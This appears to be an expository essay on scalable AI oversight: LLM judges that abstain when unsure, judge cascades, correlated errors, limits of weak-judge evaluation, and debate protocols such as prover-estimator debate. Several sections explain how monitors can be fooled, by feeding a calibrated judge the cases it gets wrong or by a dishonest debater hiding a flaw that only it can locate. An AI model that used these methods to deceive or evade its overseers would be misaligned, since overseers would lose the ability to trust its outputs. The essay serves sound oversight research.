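Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied judges that compare two answers and pick the one most people would prefer. The usual ways of measuring the judges' confidence worked badly. For example, confidence based on token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.374 for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on one set of comparisons.

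They replaced this with "simulated annotators". They show the judge five past choices by one human rater and ask for its verdict on the new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other raters and average the five probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated raters disagree. Mistral's calibration error fell to 0.075, slightly below GPT-4's 0.095 with the same method, so the small judge could estimate how often it was right about as well as the large one. It was worse at telling which of its verdicts were right, with a separation of 0.632 compared with 0.723 for GPT-4.

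Most of the improvement came from asking the model several times with different examples, and little came from imitating real people. When the researchers replaced the raters' choices with random ones, GPT-4's calibration error still fell from 0.217 to 0.113.

They set the threshold for declining using 500 human-labelled comparisons. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it computes an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. For example, if a judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 verdicts, one can be 90 percent confident that its true rate is at most about 9 percent. Each stronger judge goes through the same procedure on the cases that the weaker ones declined. The guarantee holds for at least 90 percent of possible labelled sets, whereas many conformal guarantees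 hold only on average over such sets.

The table shows results for comparisons from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8 percent of them when it ruled on every one.

| Judges, weakest first | Target agreement | Coverage | Cost, relative to GPT-4 ruling on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 68.3% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 77.6% | 22% |
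| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 85% | 60.9% | 66% |

The first row is the most encouraging for weak overseers, because three cheap judges met a target that GPT-4 missed by declining to rule on about a third of the cases. But the savings depend on using few simulated raters. With five, the cascade in the last row covered 63.2 percent of cases but cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case.

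The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, not correctness. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral compared two answers to the question of who "Nicola Tesla" was. One was "A great electrical engineer". The other was longer, and wrongly called Tesla "she" and credited her with discovering alternating current. Mistral was confident enough to rule that the longer answer was better, and the human raters unanimously agreed. If a system knows more than the people who supply the labels, a judge can meet its target by making the same mistakes they do.

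### Passing cases to a stronger judge

A newer paper, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), tested the third premise with much stronger models. JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, ruled first. The cases it declined went to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per verdict. With a confidence threshold of 90 percent, fixed in advance, JEV declined 31.5 percent of 1,610 comparisons. Together, the two judges were right on 93.4 percent of all the comparisons and cost 41 percent as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right on 92.5 percent.

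The savings shrink as the cases get harder. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, JEV declined to rule on 65 percent of the pairs and passed them on. In a later test on two new sets of difficult pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1 percent of the time. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 percent, but JEV had to pass on 74 percent of the pairs.

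The right threshold also differs between kinds of case. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6, JEV didn't need to pass on any ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, but it had to pass on 90 percent of the JudgeBench pairs. In the later test, 100 labelled pairs from each new set were enough to choose the threshold.

On some tasks the first premise fails completely. When JEV checked general chatbot answers for hallucinations without a reference text, it agreed with 53.5 percent of the human labels, which is near chance, while its average confidence was 91 percent. Its separation was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have helped. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, did only slightly better, with 56 percent agreement and 96 percent confidence.

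Other researchers have used different rules for when a weaker model should pass a case to a stronger one. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used small models' stated confidence to decide which grading decisions to pass to larger ones, which reduced costs by 49 to 81 percent. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) passes a question on whenever more than one answer remains plausible. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model estimates its chance of success while it is still writing, so it can pass the question on before finishing an answer that is likely to fail.

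All these methods need the next judge to be better than the previous one on the cases it receives. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that begin with their most accurate judge and send its least confident verdicts to others. For some types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first judge sent 20 to 30 percent of cases to other judges, and eventually fell as it sent more. For one type, sending cases to other judges made the results worse at every rate.

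### Judges that share their mistakes

A second judge can be better overall and still repeat the first one's errors. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 mistakes and repeated the other 15. Across three benchmarks, JEV reported 100 percent confidence on 2,332 cases and was wrong on about 50 of them. GPT-6 was right where JEV was right and wrong where JEV was wrong in all but two of these cases, so passing them to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes are probably labeling errors, which Li and colleagues found to be common in one of the three benchmarks.

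Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same pattern in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, where judges marked work against a list of criteria. Three other language models repeated 96 percent of JEV's most confident errors, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. Cascades from JEV to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The labels were human ratings, so the judges may have shared a stricter reading of the criteria rather than a factual mistake, but in either case a second opinion from such a similar judge adds little.

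Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how this similarity changes with capability. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. For models that give plain yes/no answers, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

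where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate for independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent and κ is 0. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong on 5 percent, they agree on 90 percent, and κ is 0.44. A cascade then has five times as many errors that neither judge can correct.

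Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though every pair compared came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. One pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. All nine judges still showed this tendency after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, so they don't establish why mistakes converge or whether the trend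 has continued. The 2026 results for JEV suggest that shared mistakes are still common.

Declining when unsure gives no protection here. A judge that shares a system's mistaken belief will usually approve the answer with high confidence.

### Measuring a system that is ahead of its judge

An overseer may also want to know how often a stronger system is right overall. Reliable labels are expensive, but the overseer can use a cheap judge to mark many more answers and a small labelled set to correct the judge's bias. If the judge approves 85 percent of answers, and its approval rate on the labelled set is three percentage points higher than the share of answers that are right, the corrected estimate is 82 percent.

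Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this saves surprisingly few labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge gives, they make a labelled set at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as informative. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. An evaluation that needed 1,000 labels would still need at least 500.

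The judge's errors explain the limit. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Its verdicts are 90 percent accurate, but only half of its rejections are correct. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. A judge that approves everything is also 90 percent accurate, but it saves no labels.

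Dorner and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for the standard correction method even when the judge states its uncertainty as calibrated probabilities, provided that the average probability it gives to the true verdict is no higher than the system's accuracy. The limit is looser if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make each label worth up to four. The theorem also applies only to estimating an average, so a weak judge could still catch individual errors.

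Without any labels, a weak judge can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose it marks yes/no answers by comparing them with its own, which are wrong on 160 of 1,000 questions. One system is right wherever the judge is, and also on 60 of those 160, so its true accuracy is 90 percent. The judge gives it 94 percent, because they disagree only on those 60. A perfect system disagrees with the judge on all 160 and gets 84 percent. If the judge recognised those 160 questions and declined to rule on them, both systems would score 100 percent on the rest. Honest uncertainty would remove the false ranking, but the judge still couldn't tell which system was better.

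Declining can also distort the estimate of a single system's accuracy, as Dorner and colleagues point out. If a system is right on 540 of the 600 cases a judge accepts and on 160 of the 400 the judge declines, its accuracy appears to be 90 percent on the accepted cases alone but is 70 percent across all 1,000.

### When there is no better judge

The third premise matters most on hard cases. JEV passed 89 percent of the pairs in the harder of the two new sets to GPT-6. If the answers came from a system that GPT-6 couldn't judge either, nearly nine-tenths of the pairs would have no reliable verdict. People would then lack oversight where they need it most, because the strongest systems are useful mainly for work that others can't do or check.

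Someone still has to decide what to do with the cases the judge declines. As an overseer, Forecaster B declined to rule on 500 of the stronger system's 1,000 answers. Without a second judge, approving all 500 would let through 200 wrong answers. Rejecting them all is safer, but it would discard 300 of the system's 600 right answers, and B's honesty can't reduce that loss.

More information can sometimes take the place of a better judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure of a factual answer looks up evidence and tries again before declining. The method bounds the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. This works for facts that somebody has already written down. Another approach makes the stronger system's work easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that trained models to write solutions a small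 verifier could evaluate, but notes that the training optimised for legible reasoning, not true conclusions.

A weak overseer may also have knowledge that the stronger system lacks. Goel and colleagues used small models, each trained on a particular task, to label training data for larger ones. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above their teachers' 79.2 percent. The larger models improved most when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. But the teachers started out better at the tasks, so this is weak evidence about overseers that are worse at everything.

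### When someone else chooses the cases

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts with 90 percent confidence, and 900 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated on these cases. Now suppose a better-informed party can recognise 50 of the 100 cases that the judge gets wrong, and has some influence over which similar cases the judge receives. If 80 percent of the new cases are of the kind it recognises and the rest are a random selection of the others, the share of right verdicts is

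$$0.2 \times \frac{900}{950} \approx 19\%.$$

The judge hasn't changed, and it still reports 90 percent every time. A threshold of 90 percent would accept all these verdicts, and about four-fifths of them would be wrong.

The problem is that calibration describes a judge together with a source of cases. Let $a$ be the rate at which cases the judge gets right reach it, and $b$ the rate for cases it gets wrong. The true chance that a verdict is right is then

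$$\frac{0.9\,a}{0.9\,a + 0.1\,b}.$$

This is 90 percent when the two rates are equal. In the example, $b$ is 38.5 times as large as $a$.

A milder version appears in Li and colleagues' results. Among pairs that JEV judged with 90 to 95 percent confidence, it was wrong on 7 of 136 (about 5 percent) when the two answers were written in the same style, and on 26 of 151 (17 percent) when the worse answer was more elaborate. The researchers had changed only which pairs JEV saw, without searching for its individual mistakes.

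Selection can happen without an opponent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous ones of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 percent of the distance is on the long spans, so the average length a person experiences while crossing is 6.8 metres. In the same way, users' questions fall into large gaps in a model's knowledge more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. Training can also select cases unintentionally. If developers reward a system whenever the judge approves, answers that the judge wrongly approves become more common.

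A guarantee can survive a change in the source of the answers. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The cascade still met its target in about 91 percent of trials, although its coverage at a target of 85 percent fell from 63 to 55 percent. But those chatbots did not choose their answers to exploit the judge.

To correct its 90 percent, the judge would need to know the ratio of $b$ to $a$. That ratio depends on how cases reach the judge and can't be calculated from the calibration cases. If the judge picks cases at random from a fixed pool that the other party can't influence, the ratio is 1. Otherwise, someone could label a random sample of the cases that actually arrive. A hundred labels would be enough to show that only about 19 percent of the verdicts are right, as long as the labeller can recognise the judge's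 mistakes and the other party doesn't later change how it selects cases.

Even then, the judge would have only one corrected number for all its cases, and at 19 percent it would decline to rule on any of them. To keep the good verdicts, it would have to recognise the same 50 cases that the better-informed party does. An auditor who could pick out those cases would have exposed the error before anyone exploited it, but a weak judge may have no such auditor.

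## Debate in which one side only assigns probabilities

A weak judge that has no auditor could use a second strong model as one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a training method called debate. One model answers a question, another tries to show that the answer is wrong, and a human who could not have answered the question decides who won. Training rewards each model for winning. The method should favour true answers if refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

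The human judge may have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check a calculation done by a logic circuit. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the circuit has about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three more for its value and its inputs. But unlike real models, the debaters in this result have unlimited computing power, as they did in the 2018 proposal, so the opponent always finds any mistake.

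### A lie with no visible flaw

Many arguments are too long to write out in full. In recursive debate, the first debater splits its claim into a few subclaims, and the opponent picks one that it believes is false. The first debater then splits that subclaim, and this repeats until the human can check the remaining subclaim. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, the human checks one of a million final steps.

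In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can defeat this method, a problem that had come up in experiments with human debaters. In the usual example, a number $N$ is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. The dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime, splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor of $N$. Both debaters can quickly find out with the Miller–Rabin test that $N$ is not prime, so they know that at least one range contains a divisor. But to say which one, they would have to factor $N$, which is infeasible for a number this large. If the honest debater picks ranges at random, the dishonest debater wins, because the debate will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide $N$.

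Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also hurts honest debaters, because when an opponent fails to find a flaw in a long argument, the judge can't tell whether the argument is sound or has a well-hidden flaw.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025 and revised it with three more authors in July 2026. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one.

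The prover begins by answering a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gave to its answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims. Both sides have agreed on a rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are".
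3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the current claim with what the estimator said about it before. If the figure has moved in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference on average. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses the difference.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

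Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 90 percent, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 percent. A prover that said "too high" gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the estimator's probability is compared with that verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stake grows by a fixed factor $\rho$ each round and reaches 1 in the last.

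Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator assigns each an equal chance of being the false one, so each has a 90 percent chance of being true, but the claim as a whole is certainly false. The estimator therefore has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If it treated the subclaims as independent, its probabilities would imply a 35 percent chance that all ten were true, and the prover could exploit the contradiction.

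The prover has to pick a subclaim without knowing where the flaw is. If it says that the estimator's 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel out. In the next round the estimator gives each new subclaim a 1 percent chance of being false, and after six rounds that chance is one in a million. With $q$ subclaims, the chances are $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on. The human will almost certainly find the last step correct, but the prover gains only a millionth of a point from this.

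The estimator knows as little about where the flaw is as forecaster A knew about its individual questions. That little knowledge is enough here because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 in the paper extends this to any kind of argument, as long as the questions come from a fixed source. Let $n$ be the length of a question in bits, $d$ the number of times the prover splits a claim, and $V$ the prover's total reward.

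- **Completeness.** Suppose some prover can answer the question and all the subclaims correctly, and its arguments are $\rho$-stable, a condition explained below. If each of these holds on at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the questions, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on at least a share $1-2\gamma$ of them, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover $A$ and every $\eta>0$, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward down to

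$$\mathbb{E}[V]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[A\text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

This estimator is a circuit of size $O(q\cdot 2^{3q}\cdot n\cdot d^2/\eta^2)$, and each gate may call the prover's own strategy.

So if $\eta$ is small, a prover that is right on 70 percent of questions can earn only about 70 percent of the reward an honest prover is guaranteed. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable. The proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The method is much like the patching of forecasts described earlier, with the prover as the auditor.

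The paper describes the estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's. This is true in the sense used in complexity theory, where the number of subclaims $q$ is a constant and polynomial factors count as modest. But with $\rho=4$, ten subclaims, six splits, and $\eta$ at 1 percent of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, the formula gives about $10^{24}$ gates per bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. The number is this large mostly because the estimator has to handle $2^{10}$ combinations of subclaims, with each extra subclaim multiplying the factor $2^{3q}$ by eight, and because the guaranteed reward is tiny and $\eta$ has to be even smaller. The formula is an upper limit, and a smaller estimator might do as well, but nobody has proved that one would.

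The proof also doesn't show how to find the estimator. Each step of the construction uses the true answers to the subclaims, which would take exponential computation to obtain, and the authors state that their algorithm "cannot be run".

The estimator is built for one particular prover, so the prover has to commit to its strategy first. The paper recommends imitating this in training by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. A second theorem applies if training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover has chosen its best strategy, given that the estimator will respond as well as possible. The prover then answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent. But the theorem requires that the conditions about stability and correct subclaims each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$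 of the questions, which is about one in 1.6 million in the same example.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is $\rho$-stable if small doubts about its subclaims can cast only limited doubt on its conclusion. More precisely, if a random process makes each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold for every such process, however many answers it makes wrong at once.

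The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support the drug. To overturn the majority, an attacker has to discredit about 100 of the 400. If the attacker chooses these at random, each supporting study has a 25 percent chance of being discredited, and the conclusion is certain to be overturned. This is the most efficient attack, so $\rho$ is 100 divided by 25, or 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, even if the flaws are correlated.

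By contrast, a mathematical proof with 100 steps fails if any step does. Someone can give each step only a 1 percent chance of being false and still be certain that one of them is, so $\rho$ is 100. Narrow majorities are also fragile. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study among those 50 changes the result, and $\rho$ is 50.

Stability protects an honest prover from an estimator that lies. Let $e_0$ be the size of the estimator's error on the original question, and $e_j$ its largest error on the subclaims of the $j$th split. The honest prover always chooses the subclaim with the largest error. By lying, the estimator saves up to $e_0/\rho^{d+1}$ at the start. It can then try to return to the truth gradually, but stability limits what it can gain in each round to $\rho e_j-e_{j-1}$ times the stake. In the last round the human's verdict costs it $e_d$. Compared with honesty,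 the estimator's total gain is at most

$$\frac{e_0}{\rho^{d+1}}+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\rho e_j-e_{j-1}}{\rho^{\,d+1-j}}-e_d\;=\;-\frac{(\rho-1)\,e_0}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

Nearly all the terms cancel, and the result is negative whenever $\rho$ is above 1 and the estimator has lied about the question.

Without stability, the estimator can benefit from lying. Suppose the claim in the example with a million steps is true, but the estimator says that one step is false and assigns every step an equal probability of being the false one. Its estimate is then off by only a millionth when the human judges the last step. With $\rho=4$, the honest prover should receive at least $1/4^7$, or about 61 millionths, but it receives only one millionth. Setting $\rho$ to 10 would make honesty worthwhile again, but the guaranteed reward would fall to a ten-millionth. Training would then need roughly as many debates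 as the argument has steps to get a useful signal.

The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments, including long proofs in which every step matters. The paper presents this as erring on the side of safety. Its authors hope that models could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs, and use this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

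Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the three authors who joined later, found and fixed an error in the 2025 version of the main theorem. The original definition of stability limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

In the example of the hidden false subclaim, suppose all ten subclaims are true but the estimator claims that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each overall probability is then off by only ten percentage points. But given that the first nine are true, the estimator must assign the tenth a probability of zero, which is off by 100 points. If all its conditional probabilities had to be within ten points of the truth, it could give the false conclusion a probability of at most 65 percent. A definition based on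 conditional probabilities can therefore miss a lie that changes each subclaim's overall probability only slightly. The corrected condition covers such lies, so it is stricter for the same $\rho$.

It is unknown whether real questions usually have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained that a form of majority voting can turn enough independent pieces of evidence into a stable argument. They added that a human judge would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent. This could be a serious problem if the evidence comes from language models, which often make the same mistakes.

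In the discussion below the post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol didn't solve the original examples. She said that in some long, fragile arguments the debaters understand the subject well enough to see quickly which part would contain a flaw, while in others, as with factoring, they can't. She would like a protocol that accepts sound arguments of the first kind, but prover-estimator debate rejects both kinds. Irving agreed with her assessment. The protocol prevents debaters from gaining an advantage through obfuscation, but it does so partly by rejecting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones.

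### A prover that knows more

So far neither model has known where the flaw was. Now suppose the prover knows which of the million steps is false, perhaps because it put the flaw there, while the estimator still gives every step the same probability of being false. The prover can choose the subclaim containing the flaw in every round and say at the end that the estimator's probability is too high. The human then finds that the last step is false, although the estimator gave it a probability of 0.999999 of being true. The prover answered the original question falsely, but it earns nearly a full point, about 16,000 times the reward guaranteed to an honest prover when $\rho$ is 4.

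The theorem rules this out by letting the estimator call the prover's strategy, work out where the prover would go, and lower its probability there. In practice, the two models must have the same knowledge. Someone in the discussion asked what happens if only the prover can locate the flaw. Irving answered that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, "we should expect arguments which A can navigate in ways B can't defend against", where A is the prover and B the estimator.

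A weak overseer therefore can't replace the estimator, just as a calibrated judge couldn't protect itself against a better-informed party that chose which cases it judged. The human benefits from honest uncertainty but can't supply it, and so needs one strong model to watch another.

The human also has to judge the last step correctly. Another commenter asked about a human who always finds pleasant claims probable and unpleasant ones improbable. Irving conceded that such a bias could corrupt the result before the debate rules applied, since it would also corrupt a process in which people checked every step.

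### Writing everything out, or checking at random

An earlier method removes the hidden flaw by making the argument longer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires a debater to write out its whole reasoning in steps that a human could judge. The opponent repeats the work and points to a wrong step, and the human checks only that step. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs about $T\log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is, and the method also works if people's judgements vary at random.

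Writing out the full argument allows fragile arguments, which prover-estimator debate rejects, but it can take far more steps. If each claim is split into ten subclaims, six levels deep, the debater would have to write out a million steps, while the prover in a recursive debate states only 60 subclaims. A model that wrote a large program would have to explain why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. It would also have to know such an explanation, but a model may have good judgement that it can't put into steps.

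In October 2026, four of the researchers who developed prover-estimator debate published a method that doesn't need the estimator's probabilities. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the prover states which of its subclaims are true. The second debater then calculates $\rho$, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these statements. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that affect the conclusion most, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

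Suppose the prover says that 400 of 600 studies support a drug, when most of the 600 do not. At least 100 of those 400 statements must be false, so a random choice among them finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If every round has a $\rho$ of 4, six rounds lead to a false final step with a probability of at least $1/4^6$, or one in 4,096. About 19,000 debates, each with one human judgement, would expose the lie with 99 percent probability. Checking every final step would take $600^6$ judgements, or about 47 quadrillion.

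Li and colleagues prove this for each question, not just on average, and for any strategy the prover might use. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The second debater needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false, so it can be far weaker than the prover. This removes the most serious limit of prover-estimator debate for a weak overseer. But random checks are enough for the same class of problems, so the estimator's carefully constructed uncertainty was not essential.

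They also prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions. Any method that can only query human judgement as a black box needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. For a proof in which every step matters, this amounts to checking the whole proof.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to using two models. Debate assumes that the models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and both assumptions may be unrealistic. Their alternative uses a single prover and cryptographic techniques. It works if changing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements in a calculation doesn't change the result. The most efficient version needs about $1/\varepsilon$ judgements, or 100 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 percent, ignoring constant factors. It is secure only against provers with limited computing power, and somebody has to describe the whole calculation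 precisely in advance. Such methods fail when the result depends on every judgement, because the verifier would then have to check them all.

| Method | Models it needs | Human judgements | Arguments it can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two, with the honest one able to repeat the reasoning | A constant number | Those written out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Two that know about the same | One per debate, in about $\rho^d$ debates | Stable ones |
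| Random checks (Li and colleagues) | A strong prover and a possibly much weaker opponent | One per debate, in about $\rho^d$ debates | Stable ones |
| Single prover (Chen and colleagues) | One | About $1/\varepsilon$ | Robust calculations described in advance |

### Training the debaters

The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the Brier score of its probabilities, using these judges' labels, and the prover with reinforcement learning.

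The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve. In a sample debate it gave every subclaim a probability near 50 percent, even though it could read the text. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't match what this kind of training can learn, and that the failure is structural. Their evidence is too limited to establish this. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 steps took four days. None of the tests contained deliberately obfuscated arguments. A prover that can't split a claim sensibly doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a capable prover would learn. It does show that a language model may struggle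 to give good probabilities for subclaims, even with direct feedback.

Theory also gives reasons to expect trouble. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier work assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts and never see the true answers. For some problems, competing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes.

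The judge's errors can also multiply. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most $D$ mistakes, but $k$ wrong verdicts cause on the order of $Dk$ mistakes. Suppose $D$ is 20 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the learner makes about 2,000 mistakes, an error rate of 20 percent compared with the judge's 1 percent. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every round, its error rate would approach 1 percent. These are worst cases, but they matter for a method that is checked against the truth only by a human verdict on the last step.

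The choice of judge may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this result from five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Replacing the human judge with a small model would make training much cheaper, but could lose the benefit of the debate.

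These experiments used ordinary debates, without an estimator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 study that also used ordinary debate, as one of four oversight games it compared. The study measured the gap in strength between overseer and system with Elo ratings, as in chess. At a given gap, debate had the highest success rate, but the success rate in all four games fell as the system became stronger.
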